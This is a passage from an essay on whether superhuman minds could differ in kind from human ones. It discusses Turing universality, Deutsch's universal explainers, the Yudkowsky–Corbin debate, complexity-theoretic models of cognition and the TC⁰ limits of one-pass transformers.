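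The natural reply is that nobody can teach an ant to operate a Turing machine, whereas most adults could learn in an afternoon. This seems to me a much better place to put the threshold, but it is a threshold for learning, and Turing's results don't show that a creature that crosses it can learn everything. It also isn't clear that everyone crosses it. Some participants in *Greg Egan and the Incomprehensible*, a 2011 discussion, suspect that some people don't, because they cannot manipulate symbols reliably enough to get from one equation to the next.

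In December 2025, the AI researcher Yann LeCun called human generality an illusion. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) quotes him as saying that we think of ourselves as general because the only problems we can apprehend are the ones we can think of. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argues that brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines, whose architecture could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

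LeCun then conceded that the brain is Turing complete in theory, meaning it could carry out any computation a Turing machine can. But according to Webull, a brokerage that carries financial news, he called it highly inefficient for most computational problems and said it can represent only a vanishing fraction of all possible functions. The fraction is so small because a function of m yes-or-no inputs assigns a yes-or-no answer to each of 2ᵐ combinations, so writing down an arbitrary one takes 2ᵐ bits. At 60 inputs that is about 10¹⁸ bits, and at 300 it is more than any physical memory could hold.

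The count is correct, but the limit it describes applies to every physical mind, so it can't distinguish a human from a superintelligence. LeCun described the disagreement as largely semantic, and I think he is right. Hassabis was talking about what a brain could learn with unlimited resources, and LeCun about what it can do with the resources it has.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch makes the bolder claim that people can explain anything that can be explained. He is responding to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond our brains just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. In the reply, reproduced in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, Deutsch argues that if we lack speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If we lack something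 that no automation could supply, he argues, then Rees is in effect claiming that the world is not explicable, which Deutsch regards as an appeal to the supernatural, no better than belief in Persephone and the other Greek gods.

The first half of this is plausible, at least for problems where the extra speed and memory can be external to the brain. The second half is too hasty, because one kind of mind might be able to hold an explanation that another can't. Quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees but not physicists, and nobody thinks it is supernatural. Deutsch would answer that the comparison fails because chimpanzees don't explain anything. But this assumes that the ability to explain has only one level, which is what Rees was questioning.

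Deutsch expects a single grade because of what he calls the jump to universality, in which a small change in a system's rules takes it from a limited range to an unlimited one. For example, a number system that needs a new symbol for each larger unit, as Roman numerals do, eventually runs out of symbols, while ten digits and a rule about position are enough to write every whole number. There is nothing further to gain if one only wants whole numbers, but the same digits cannot express one half without an additional convention. A system is universal over some domain, and its users may have no way of knowing what lies outside it.

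Deutsch is more careful than some of his followers. He distinguishes the computational repertoire of brains, which he thinks is already universal, from the capacity to explain. His "guess" is that every AI would be a person, meaning a general-purpose explainer. He thinks there could be other levels of universality, and assumes only "tentatively" that consciousness and related attributes arrived in a single jump. That assumption does not follow from Turing's mathematics, so his version of the argument depends on a conjecture about minds.

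*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) argues that Deutsch makes a category mistake. All Turing-complete computers can compute the same things in theory, but no one would call them equally capable, because their speed and memory differ. The paper also reports Deutsch's reply that people could be augmented. I doubt this rescues the comparison, because if a person has to become a superintelligence to understand one, the gap between them was real. A participant in the online discussion imagines adding hardware to their brain so gradually that it became part of them. This later self might understand anything, but it could not necessarily explain what it knew to the present self, any more than an adult could explain to a kindergartner what group theory implies for semiconductors. The child could learn to manipulate the symbols but would have no idea why anyone would want to.

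### Comparing civilisations

Some defenders of universality compare civilisations instead of individuals. Human civilisation has built aircraft and rockets, and chimpanzees never will unless they evolve into something cleverer. These defenders cannot think of anything useful that a superintelligence could do but human civilisation could not do within the lifetime of the universe. They conclude that a superintelligence would do the same things we do, only more efficiently.

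If the claim is about human civilisation, no individual has to live long enough or remember enough, because people write down their results and others continue the work. But civilisation could also build a superintelligence and let it do the work, so the claim's defenders have to exclude that option or the claim becomes trivial.

A bigger weakness is that the argument relies on what people can think of. Shortly before humans appeared, a chimpanzee comparing itself with ants might also have failed to think of anything better than a chimpanzee. Defenders respond that describing a problem is usually much easier than solving it. Mathematicians can state many problems they can't solve, so we should at least be able to describe any problems that are permanently beyond us. This response is reasonable for problems we can express in our language, but less convincing for problems that depend on concepts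 we don't have.

Whether civilisation can match a faster mind also depends on the time limit. In a century, a mind that thinks a million times faster than civilisation would make as much progress as we would in 100 million years. Civilisation could match that well within the lifetime of the universe, but not within a century. Chimpanzees would fail to build a rocket by either deadline, which is the strongest reason to think that the gap between us and a superhuman mind is unlike the gap between chimpanzees and us.

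### Following the steps and understanding the result

Lee Corbin defended something very close to the third premise in a mailing-list debate (Corbin 2002). He called an entity universally intelligent if it could understand anything given enough time, and thought that most adults and some children qualified. He thought language was crucial because it lets people build on earlier results by "chunking" them, which means treating a complicated result as a single unit.

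The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: Universality of Human Intelligence*, replied that a simple processor with unlimited memory and time would then be universally intelligent, since it could simulate a mind that understands something. But the processor itself understands nothing. He compared it to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980 in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. The person produces perfect replies without knowing what the conversation is about.

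Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Yudkowsky thinks this is a fallacy, because the understanding could belong to the process that the person is carrying out, which simulates a Chinese speaker. On both accounts, the person with the rulebook does not understand Chinese, so being able to simulate a mind is not enough to understand what it understands.

Yudkowsky applies the same point to superintelligence in *Fun Theory*. He imagines a human-level worker, Carol, who performs the individual steps of a Turing machine that implements a superintelligence having fun. Carol soon gets bored, because she sees a long series of repetitive operations and none of the higher levels of organisation they make up.

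A person can also understand something about a calculation without carrying it out. The Ackermann function takes two whole numbers and grows so fast that its value at 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits. With endless notebooks, a person could in principle calculate its value at 5 and 5 and learn nothing of interest. But a student can prove in a few lines that the calculation must eventually finish, without doing any of it.

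Corbin's best reply was a story about a mathematician who spends a trillion years on one result that a superintelligence found in 2061. The result is that X implies Y. X consists of conditions A, B, C and many more, each with its own long explanation, and the mathematician has to look some of them up. At every level he understands how the parts fit together. He admits that the superintelligences know things he can't understand, but insists that they don't understand them either. He says those things just work, like the solution to a difficult chess ending with rook and bishop against two knights, or tomorrow's weather.

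The next day, Yudkowsky objected that Corbin had picked a convenient case, in which everything breaks down into concepts of human size. Suppose X and Y are each too large for a human brain to represent, even though they greatly simplify the system they describe. For illustration, suppose a brain can hold 10¹⁵ bits, and a system that would take 10³⁰ bits to record in full has a shortest description of 10²⁰ bits. A larger mind could hold that description, which is far shorter than the full record but still 100,000 times too big for a human brain. A person could process it piece by piece on paper without ever seeing it as a whole. Yudkowsky also expected a superintelligence to find regularities in the chess ending, and thought people could understand some of them.

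The disagreement is about whether everything that any mind can understand can be broken into pieces that people can understand. Every computation can be broken into small steps, because that is how a Turing machine works. But Corbin also needs the intermediate results to mean something to the person keeping track of them. Yudkowsky says that the systems that can be broken down this way are a tiny fraction of all the systems with regularities to find, but he doesn't prove it. Even if he is right, most possible systems never occur, and the ones in our universe may be unusually easy to break down. I don't see how to settle this without examples.

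Proofs partly support Corbin. A person who can check one line of a formal proof can in principle check a million lines, and so can be certain that a theorem is true. But that person may not see why it is true, which is already a practical concern with long machine-written proofs.

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, gives what I find the clearest objection to the whole argument. An ant with billions of years and galaxies of notebooks might come to understand human civilisation, but no such ant has ever existed, and the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant. Gwern also asks how the ant was set up to use the notebooks well.

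This leaves defenders with an awkward choice about what "universal" means. They might mean only the capacity to follow rules with unlimited time and paper. One contributor to *Greg Egan and the Incomprehensible* has little doubt that someone could train a chimpanzee to simulate a human brain on those terms. That seems very doubtful, but if it were true, chimpanzees and people would both be above the threshold despite the enormous gap between them, and a similar gap could exist between people and something else. Or defenders might mean a capacity to grasp abstractions, which people have and chimpanzees lack. The conclusion then looks more plausible, but the theorem about Turing machines no longer supports it.

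### Reasons to expect higher levels

Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) distinguishes two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind that runs faster. Vinge took this seriously, and believed that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers could find a way out. "Strong superhumanity" is more than an increase in clock speed, though he found it hard to say what it would be. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life.

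Speed alone presumably wouldn't bring a dog's mind to the human level. Aaronson can accept this, because he puts dogs below the threshold and people above it. The example shows that speed isn't enough for some minds, but showing that it isn't enough for ours requires a separate reason to think that there are levels above the human one.

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Complex Novelty* is about whether an immortal mind would run out of interesting things to learn. He believes that some insights require a large enough brain with the right design, that human brains are not the best possible in this respect, and that there is probably no best possible brain. The novelist Greg Egan, in contrast, thinks people have already crossed a threshold that puts them on an equal footing with any other being capable of abstract reasoning, even if others think faster or have more facts available.

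Yudkowsky draws mathematical support for his position from the Busy Beaver numbers. The Nth is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with N states and two symbols can take on a blank tape before it stops. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and in 2024 an online collaboration proved that the fifth is 47,176,870. No single program can compute them all. If one could, it would solve the halting problem, because any such machine with N states that was still running after the Nth Busy Beaver number of steps would never stop. Yudkowsky takes this to suggest that there are infinitely many deep insights that don't reduce to earlier ones.

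He calls the argument suggestive, not conclusive, and I think it is weaker than that. It does show that no fixed method is enough for the whole sequence, but that is as true of a superintelligence as of a person. Both could respond by adopting new methods or stronger axioms, and nothing in the mathematics links the ability to find these to brain size.

A less formal reason seems better to me. If there is only one level of general intelligence, it happens to be the level at which our ancestors could invent farming and cities, which one commenter on Egan's view calls a contingent miracle. In evolutionary terms, humans built civilisations almost as soon as they were clever enough to do so, which suggests that we are close to the minimum intelligence required. One reply is that if crossing the threshold makes civilisation possible, the first species to cross it would naturally be just above it.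 That explains why we are near the threshold, but it gives no reason to think that no higher level exists.

Bostrom's distinction between direct and indirect reach helps separate what is right in the universality argument from what is wrong. His three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach because each could eventually build the others, and people may belong in this group too. If we can build a superintelligence, or build something that builds one, then whatever it can do is within our indirect reach. No dog could have set out to create a human, so the comparison with dogs fails in this respect. But minds with equal indirect reach can still differ vastly in direct reach. For example, the parents of a great mathematician may not be able to follow any of the theorems that they have, in a sense, produced.

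### Pinker, Aaronson and von Neumann

In June 2022 Aaronson debated superintelligence with the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thought that even "general intelligence" was a meaningless concept. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) admitted he had no principled definition and instead gave the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say, a thousand times faster. Given the physics Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Together with sped-up copies of other great minds, it would run intellectual circles around humanity, "not exactly as we do around chimpanzees, but not exactly unlike it either".

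Pinker objected that the space of possible theories is exponentially large, so a thousandfold speed-up would barely affect the time needed to find the right one. He thought the quality of the search mattered instead. He is right about speed in a blind search, where a factor of a thousand covers only about ten more yes-or-no choices. But Aaronson answered that the imagined AI has Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts as well as the extra speed. He had made only its speed superhuman because he didn't want to assume anything that might be impossible. Pinker's other objection is harder to answer. Faster thinking doesn't shorten experiments, so scientists who thought a thousand times faster would not speed up science by the same factor.

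A month later Pinker called superintelligence incoherent in the same sense as Superman's powers, which anyone can list and would recognise, though no single thing in the world corresponds to the list. He added that if superintelligence just meant a very high IQ score, we would have had it since the 1970s, because simple programs could already beat people at recalling strings of digits and at other parts of the tests.

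In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson replied that if we could recognise something, the idea of it is coherent, and the only remaining question is whether it can exist. This time he set aside "mere memory or calculation speed" and described a mind whose understanding and insight exceed John von Neumann's by as much as von Neumann's exceeded an ordinary person's. He saw no reason to think that evolution had come close to the limit, since human brains had to fit through the birth canal and run on very little energy, and being good at algebraic number theory did not help our ancestors survive.

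This fits the conclusion of his 2008 post better than one might expect. Von Neumann and the average person are both above the threshold, and each can learn from the other. A mind as far ahead of von Neumann as he was ahead of the average person could also be above it, and still not be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. Aaronson considers only one such step, though repeating it many times might eventually produce a gap that large.

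It fits his 2008 reasoning less well. There he treated speed as the main advantage a mind could have over ours, so slowing that mind down would be enough to let us follow it. An average person might well be able to follow one of von Neumann's proofs in extreme slow motion, and even learn to reproduce it. But coming up with the proof is a different ability, and no one would gain it by watching von Neumann's life at a thousandth of the speed.

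## Attempts to place human thinking in a complexity class

The argument from universality is about what people could do with unlimited time. Another way to compare minds would be to find the complexity class of the problems people can solve efficiently, then ask whether the class for a superhuman mind would be larger. Several researchers have attempted at least the first step.

Human thinking is hard to place in a complexity class mainly because complexity classes concern inputs of unlimited size, and a person can take in only a limited amount. Someone who read ten words a second nonstop for a hundred years would read about 32 billion words. As with ordinary chess, a finite table could hold all of this reader's replies, so everything the reader computes in a lifetime takes constant time in big-O terms.

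A more useful answer requires imagining a person without these limits. Linguists do something similar when they say that English has sentences of every length, although nobody could finish one of a billion words. There are several ways to do this for thinking, and the answer depends heavily on which one is used. One can treat a single ability, such as seeing an analogy, as a procedure that applies to situations of any size. One can give the person endless paper, or imagine an endless series of generations, each with a larger brain than the last. Or one can leave the person unexplained and count how often a machine needs the person's help.

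### Tractable cognition

Psychologists often describe a mental ability as a function, which specifies the output for each possible input. For analogy, the input might be a description of two situations and the output the best match between them. Such a theory defines the correct output but doesn't explain how the brain finds it. To apply complexity theory, researchers assume that the function is defined for inputs of any size, and that people fail on very large ones only because they run out of time, attention or memory.

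According to the philosopher Pantsar, Marcello Frixione was among those who argued, in 2001, that only functions in P are feasible models of human cognitive abilities. Brains have limited time and memory, yet people understand most sentences as soon as they hear them. If P ≠ NP, a theory that equates such an ability with an NP-hard function implies that people can do something no brain could do on large inputs, so the theory must be wrong. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij calls this view the P-Cognition thesis. It is a rule for choosing between theories and was not derived from timing people on increasingly large problems.

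The rule excludes some theories that look reasonable. On a strict reading, the sentence "most of the guests know each other" means that more than half the guests form a group in which everyone knows everyone else. Deciding whether that is true is NP-complete, like the question about groups of friends on Facebook. Yet English speakers understand the sentence without trouble, and they could easily check it at a dinner for eight.

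Van Rooij therefore proposed a weaker thesis, which allows a function to be hard in general as long as it is easy whenever some feature of the input is small. Suppose a host has 100 acquaintances and wants to leave out at most five of them so that no two guests are enemies. There are about 75 million ways to leave out five people, and the host could test them all.

A better method is to look for any pair of enemies still on the list. At least one of them must be left out, so the host makes two copies of the list, crosses one enemy off the first copy and the other off the second, and repeats the procedure with both copies. Each round uses one of the five permitted omissions, so the copying stops after five rounds. This produces at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 lists, including the original. Each list has at most 4,950 pairs to check, so the method takes at most about 310,000 steps.

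With 1,000 acquaintances and the same five omissions, the method takes about 31 million steps, which is still easy for a computer. With 50 omissions, it could produce more than 2 × 10¹⁵ lists, even for the original 100 acquaintances. Nearly all the difficulty comes from the number of omissions rather than the number of acquaintances.

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a feature k if some method solves it in at most f(k) × nᶜ steps, where f depends only on k and c is a constant. For the host's method, f(k) is about 2ᵏ⁺¹ and c is 2. Testing every group of k people takes roughly nᵏ steps, which does not qualify because the exponent of n rises with k. Whether a problem qualifies also depends on the feature. Theorists have long conjectured that no such method exists if k is the number of people to invite rather than the number to leave out.

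*A Note On Tractability and AI* (2013) describes van Rooij's FPT-Cognition thesis as requiring human cognitive capacities to be fixed-parameter tractable for one or more features that are small in practice. Every function in P meets this requirement, so the thesis is weaker than Frixione's P-Cognition thesis. The argument for preferring the weaker thesis is that the P-Cognition thesis can lead researchers to reject a true theory because of inputs that people never encounter.

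Dedre Gentner's 1983 theory treats an analogy as a match between two networks of relations. When people compare an atom to the solar system, they pair the nucleus with the sun and the electrons with the planets, because the relations between them correspond. Finding the best match is NP-hard. But if each situation has only four objects, there are just 24 ways to pair them, and the corresponding relations in each pairing are quick to count. With twenty objects on each side, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ pairings. *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models*, by van Rooij, Evans and colleagues, uses Gentner's theory to show how to look for restrictions on inputs that make a model tractable. If everyday analogies involve only a few objects, the theory could be right about people even though the general problem is hard.

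Gentner and Arthur Markman answered instead that people use shortcuts and often settle for a good match rather than the best one. That is plausible, but it changes the theory. If people regularly choose something other than the best match, they are computing a different function, and the theory should specify which one.

The weaker thesis also has a problem, because a determined theorist can usually find some feature that happens to be small. Supporting it therefore requires independent evidence that the feature is small in daily life and that people do worse when it grows. The evidence so far is mixed. *Tractability and the computational mind*, a review of work on categories, the meaning of sentences and social reasoning, describes several cases in which the P-Cognition thesis fails and the weaker one holds. In one case of social reasoning, however, the difficulty people have does not match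 the task's computational complexity.

The fact that brains are finite is also not enough to establish either thesis. Some polynomial-time methods are too slow to be practical, and some exponential-time ones are fast on small inputs, so both theses are better as rules of thumb for psychologists than as measurements of the mind.

Neither thesis would separate a superhuman mind from a human one, because the reason for accepting them is that people have limited resources, and so does everything else. *A Note On Tractability and AI* extends the weaker thesis to AI systems on this basis. Van Rooij and colleagues have since argued that learning human-like AI is intractable, but that is a separate claim about training. Two minds could still differ in how large a value of k they can handle. A mind a million times faster than the host could use the same method to leave out about twenty more people,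 but its complexity class would not change.

### Whether people solve NP-complete problems efficiently

If people could solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time, Frixione's thesis would be much weaker. Aaronson considers this possibility while looking for a task that people can do and computers can't. He thinks such an ability would be excellent evidence that no efficient program can imitate a person, but he sees no reason to believe people have it.

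Aaronson's main counterexample is factoring. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would also factor large numbers quickly, because anyone can check a proposed factor by division. People are terrible at factoring large numbers, and computers are much better at it. He points out that when theorists call a problem intractable, they generally mean one that seems at least as hard for people as for computers.

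Aaronson even doubts that people can solve everything in P. Testing whether a number is prime is in P, and so is deciding whether everyone at a dance can pair off with someone they are willing to dance with. But the methods are sophisticated, and few people could carry them out on large inputs in their heads, though they could do so slowly with pencil and paper. Aaronson asks why paper should count as part of human ability if a computer does not. He mentions Andrew Drucker, who showed how to use a collection of stock photographs to extend memory for mental arithmetic. A laptop already belongs to a larger class than its owner if the rules exclude paper, photographs and computers, but not if they allow paper.

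One possibility Aaronson discusses is that painting and poetry are incomparable with NP-complete problems, so that a fast method for either would not help with the other. Efficient machines might then still fail to match human ability. Theorists know of plausible examples of this relationship. For instance, nobody knows how to reduce the simulation of quantum computers to NP-complete problems, or the reverse.

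If an efficient procedure could recognise a great poem, writing one would be an NP search problem, because the finished poem would be its own evidence. Placing the writing of great poetry outside NP therefore requires that no efficient procedure can recognise it. But readers recognise it in a few minutes, so one has to assume that no efficient machine could imitate a reader, which is close to what the example was supposed to establish.

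The other possibility is that people solve interesting special cases faster than any machine, because they notice patterns. Aaronson's example is the pigeonhole principle, which states that 1,001 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only 1,000 holes. Expressing this as a satisfiability problem like 3-SAT takes 1,001,000 variables, one for each combination of pigeon and hole. About 500 million conditions state that every pigeon has a hole and no two share one. A person sees at once that there is no solution, but the standard programs that Aaronson describes try one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution, the simple form of reasoning on which most such programs rely, always needs exponentially many steps for this problem.

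Aaronson replies that anyone who relies on this example has to explain what a "higher-level pattern" is and why no efficient program could ever detect one. This seems right for two reasons. First, Stephen Cook had already shown in 1976 that the pigeonhole principle has a proof of polynomial length if the program may define new variables, so the limit applies to a style of reasoning and not to machines in general. Second, the words "pigeon" and "hole" help people a good deal. Someone given the same 500 million conditions in random order, with meaningless variable names, would probably not see the answer either.

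In 2011 Aaronson suggested that people might be better than machines at the search problem of designing faster algorithms. That example became hard to use in October 2026, when AI systems found subexponential algorithms for 3-SAT. His other example, the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, took mathematicians more than 350 years, but it is a single instance and can't show how solving time grows with problem size.

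Aaronson discusses the lack of evidence that people can go beyond polynomial-time computation, but he does not prove that they cannot. If people are confined to polynomial time, a machine that solved NP-complete problems efficiently would differ from them in kind. A superhuman mind without that ability could still spot patterns that people miss and so solve more of the special cases. Complexity classes do not reflect this advantage because they depend on the worst case.

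### Wiedermann's upper bound

The physicist Roger Penrose believes that the human mind can do things no Turing machine can. Gödel proved that a consistent system of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Penrose, following the philosopher John Lucas, argued that mathematicians can nevertheless see that their rules are consistent, so no machine can imitate them. Aaronson answers that a machine does not have to follow rules it knows to be consistent if we let it make occasional mistakes, as we let people. Mathematicians have also been wrong about consistency, as Gottlob Frege was when he trusted a system that turned out to contain a contradiction.

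In 2012, the Czech computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann reached a similar conclusion about human powers in a different way, then used it to argue against superintelligence. He began with a machine that has finitely many states, reads an endless stream of inputs and responds as it goes. This seems a fair model of a brain at one moment. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that a kilogram of matter in a one-litre volume can store at most about 10³¹ bits, so it has finitely many configurations.

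To allow for learning and evolution beyond any fixed size, Wiedermann imagined an infinite sequence of these machines. Each machine takes over from the last and keeps some of its states, so information passes down the sequence. The sequence doesn't have to be one that a program could generate. Wiedermann and Jan van Leeuwen had proved that such a sequence has the same power as an interactive Turing machine that receives "advice", extra information that depends only on how much input has arrived so far.

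Advice can be powerful enough to solve the halting problem. For each combined length of program and input, the advice identifies the pair that runs longest before stopping. The machine runs that pair alongside the program and input being tested. If the tested program is still running when the other stops, it will never stop. Wiedermann concluded that cognitive systems can in principle do more than any Turing machine.

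He then proposed the class Σ₂ as an upper bound on human-level intelligence. Σ₂ belongs to the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts problems by the form of the question and ignores running time. The halting problem is one level below, in Σ₁, because the question is whether *there is* a time at which the program has stopped, and one can check each time mechanically. A Σ₂ question has the form "is there an x such that, for every y, some checkable fact holds?" One example is whether a program stops on only finitely many inputs, which means there is a size such that, for every larger input and every length of time, the program is still running.

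Σ₂ can also be described using machines that never stop and are always in either a red or a green state. Such a machine answers yes if it eventually stays green, and van Leeuwen and Wiedermann proved that these machines recognise exactly the problems in Σ₂. For the halting problem, the machine stays red while it runs the program and turns green if the program stops. Its final colour is always correct, but someone watching a red machine can never tell whether it will change. In a related process called learning in the limit, a learner eventually settles on the right answer without knowing when that has happened. *Logic and Complexity in Cognitive Science* discusses this process, along with Gödel's theorem, as a possible objection to the thesis that all human cognitive tasks are computable.

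The last step of Wiedermann's argument uses the Busy Beaver numbers, which grow faster than any computable function. For machines with ten states, the number exceeds a tower of powers made of 7,625,597,484,987 threes. Exponential growth in computing power of the kind Kurzweil predicted would never catch up. Wiedermann concluded that machines might reach the human level but could not make substantial progress towards the interesting levels above it.

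The conclusion does not follow from the upper bound, because two minds can both fall within Σ₂ and still differ greatly in ability. Σ₂ contains P, PSPACE and EXPTIME, along with everything a pocket calculator can do. Wiedermann accepts that people cannot solve every problem in Σ₂, so a mind could far surpass them and remain within the bound.

The extra power also comes from the idealisation rather than from any property of brains. If a sequence of machines never has to end and no program has to generate it, the nth machine can contain a table of the right answers for inputs of length n. An endless series of ever larger pocket calculators would also qualify. Any actual series of brains or computers passes through finitely many stages. Wiedermann's proof shows only that the advice exists, and he acknowledges that nobody knows how to obtain it.

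Under Wiedermann's model, some minds could solve problems that others cannot solve at all. The model has infinitely many levels of increasingly powerful systems, some above the human level, but a system reaches a higher level only by receiving more uncomputable advice. Wiedermann thinks people and machines without such advice face the same limits. He also expects future systems to solve problems within human reach much faster and more reliably than people do. That could be enough for superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, so Wiedermann's argument is against a much stronger notion of superintelligence.

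### Machines that may consult a person

The remaining approach classifies problems rather than describing human thinking. In the 1980s, researchers began to call a problem "AI-complete" if solving it seemed to require a machine as intelligent as a person. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with NP-complete, but it had no formal definition. In 2007, Dafna Shahaf and Eyal Amir proposed a way to make such ideas precise. Amir was interested in tasks that are easy for people and hard for computers. *Hard Problems for Artificial Intelligence, Easy Problems for Humans*, a University of Illinois description of his project, gives the example of telling whether a picture of a chair makes sense or shows the chair hanging in mid-air.

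Shahaf and Amir defined a Turing machine that can send questions to a person and use the replies. They described a method's complexity with two growth rates, one for the person's effort and one for the machine's. The encyclopedia article *AI-complete* (2009) lists their results.

| Task | Human effort | Machine effort |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising printed characters | O(1) | polynomial |
| Turing test of n sentences, if the person remembers the conversation | O(n) | O(n) |
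| The same test, if the machine has to resend the conversation each time | O(n) | O(n²) |
| The same test, if the person also needs time to read what the machine sends | O(n²) | O(n²) |
| Image classification by the person alone | O(n) | O(n) |
| Image classification with less reliance on the person | O(log n) | O(n log n) |

For printed text, the human effort does not grow with the length of the document, since a person could name each character shape once and leave the matching to the machine. The Turing test takes more human effort because every sentence needs a new reply. If the person forgets everything between questions, the machine has to resend the whole conversation each time, which adds up to 5,050 sentences over a 100-sentence conversation. In image classification, machine work can replace some of the human work. If n is a million images, log n is about 20, so the person's share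 can become tiny if the machine does roughly twenty times as much work.

These figures describe the best methods Shahaf and Amir had, and better software can lower them. Programs now recognise printed text with no human effort, for example. The classes therefore measure how much human help machines require at a given stage of technology, rather than how much people can do.

Roman Yampolskiy tried to turn the same idea into a full theory of completeness in 2012. He explains in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* that Shahaf and Amir had defined several versions of the imaginary person, called a human oracle. One answers in constant time, another takes longer over longer questions, a third is right only with a certain probability, and a fourth responds to payment. Yampolskiy's own oracle combines the abilities of every human mind. A problem is AI-complete if this oracle can solve it and if every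 other problem the oracle can solve can be translated into it in polynomial time.

Yampolskiy proves that the Turing test is AI-complete by pointing out that the judge could pose any problem that people can solve. Chess is not AI-complete, because a position on an ordinary board can encode only a little information. Programming is "AI-hard", meaning at least as hard as the AI-complete problems, but Yampolskiy places it outside the class of problems people can solve, because an assignment might be to write a program that passes the Turing test, which nobody was known to have done in 2012. People have since written language models that pass some versions of the test, so a class defined by human abilities, unlike P, can change as people learn to do new things.

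An earlier exchange exposed a more basic difficulty, which is that one can't say which problems are complete for human intelligence without first knowing what people can do. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, wrote in 2007 that nobody had proved any problem AI-complete. As a candidate, he suggested deciding whether a sentence of first-order logic is valid, meaning true under every interpretation. No Turing machine can do this for all sentences. Shipman (2007), in *AI-completeness*, replied that the problem looked AI-hard but would be AI-complete only if people can compute things that machines can't.

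Yampolskiy includes superintelligence in a diagram of the problems that different minds can solve, where its region contains those of people, animals and existing AI programs. But this follows from his definition of superintelligence as an agent that outperforms all others in every environment. He also thinks that a human mind with more memory and faster hardware would essentially be such an agent, which suggests that human and superhuman intelligence differ in resources.

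One could compare two minds in Shahaf and Amir's framework by replacing the person with a superhuman adviser. If the adviser could answer any instance of an NP-complete problem in one step, the machine could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. With a person who can't do this, the machine would have no such guarantee. That would be a difference in kind on the polynomial reading, but only because the theorist assumed which questions each adviser can answer.

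## Formal models in which two minds belong to different classes

Some models give better reasons for placing two minds in different classes than an assumption about what an adviser can answer. One compares a language model that answers immediately with the same model after it has written out its reasoning. In another, a person judges the claims of a far more powerful AI system. A third compares quantum computers with ordinary ones. In each case, the difference might come from the mind, its equipment or the theorist's assumptions.

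### Language models that answer in one pass

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys their power from the viewpoint of complexity theory. A transformer represents each token of its input as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed number of layers. Each layer updates all the lists in parallel. It first adds information from other tokens to each list through "attention", a weighted average that gives more weight to more relevant tokens, and then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model produces one token.

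A model with 100 layers does 100 rounds of work whether a question has ten words or 100,000. The longer question takes more work in each round.

Circuits of fixed depth have the same property. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve at every input length, with a number of gates that grows only polynomially with that length. Each gate may read any number of signals, and some gates output 1 when most of their signals are 1. A simple program must be able to construct the circuit for each length, because otherwise the circuits could contain uncomputable answers, like the advice in Wiedermann's model. Such circuits can add, multiply and sort. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in P.

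Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. Attention computes a weighted average, which is essentially a sum, and a circuit of fixed depth can add n numbers. Each layer therefore needs only a fixed depth, as does a fixed number of layers. The proof assumes that the model stores each number in about log n bits, which is enough to label every position in the input (20 bits for a million tokens). *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to transformers with far more precise arithmetic than any practical system uses.

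Transformers have this limit because they compute in parallel, which also lets companies train them on thousands of chips at once. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any equally parallel design would have a similar limit. Making the model bigger doesn't remove the limit, so a two-layer toy model and one with a trillion parameters both lie in TC⁰ when they answer in one pass, although the larger one is far more capable.

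### Keeping track of five balls

The standard example of a task that is probably too sequential for TC⁰ is following a shuffle. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) discusses it in detail. Suppose five balls lie in the order A B C D E. Someone swaps the first and third balls, which gives C B A D E, then the third and fifth, which gives C B E D A, then the second and fourth, which gives C D E B A. The task is to give the order after n swaps. There are only 120 possible orders, so a finite automaton with 120 states can follow any number of swaps by updating its state after each one.

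Much of this work can happen in parallel. Two successive swaps amount to a single rearrangement, which a team can work out without knowing where the balls are. The team could divide 1,024 swaps into 512 neighbouring pairs, combine the swaps in every pair at the same time, then combine the 512 results into 256, and so on. This takes ten rounds to produce a single rearrangement, and 2,048 swaps would take eleven. The number of rounds grows only in proportion to log n, but a model with a fixed number of layers eventually has too few layers to carry them out.

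A cleverer method might need only a fixed number of rounds, as simpler tasks do. To tell whether a light is on after n presses of its switch, you only need to count the presses. With four balls, the order of the swaps matters, but the problem can still be split into a few stages in which counting is enough. The five-ball problem can't be split this way, and David Barrington proved in 1989 that it is complete for NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to log n. A fixed-depth method for five balls would therefore put all of NC¹ inside TC⁰, which most theorists think is impossible.

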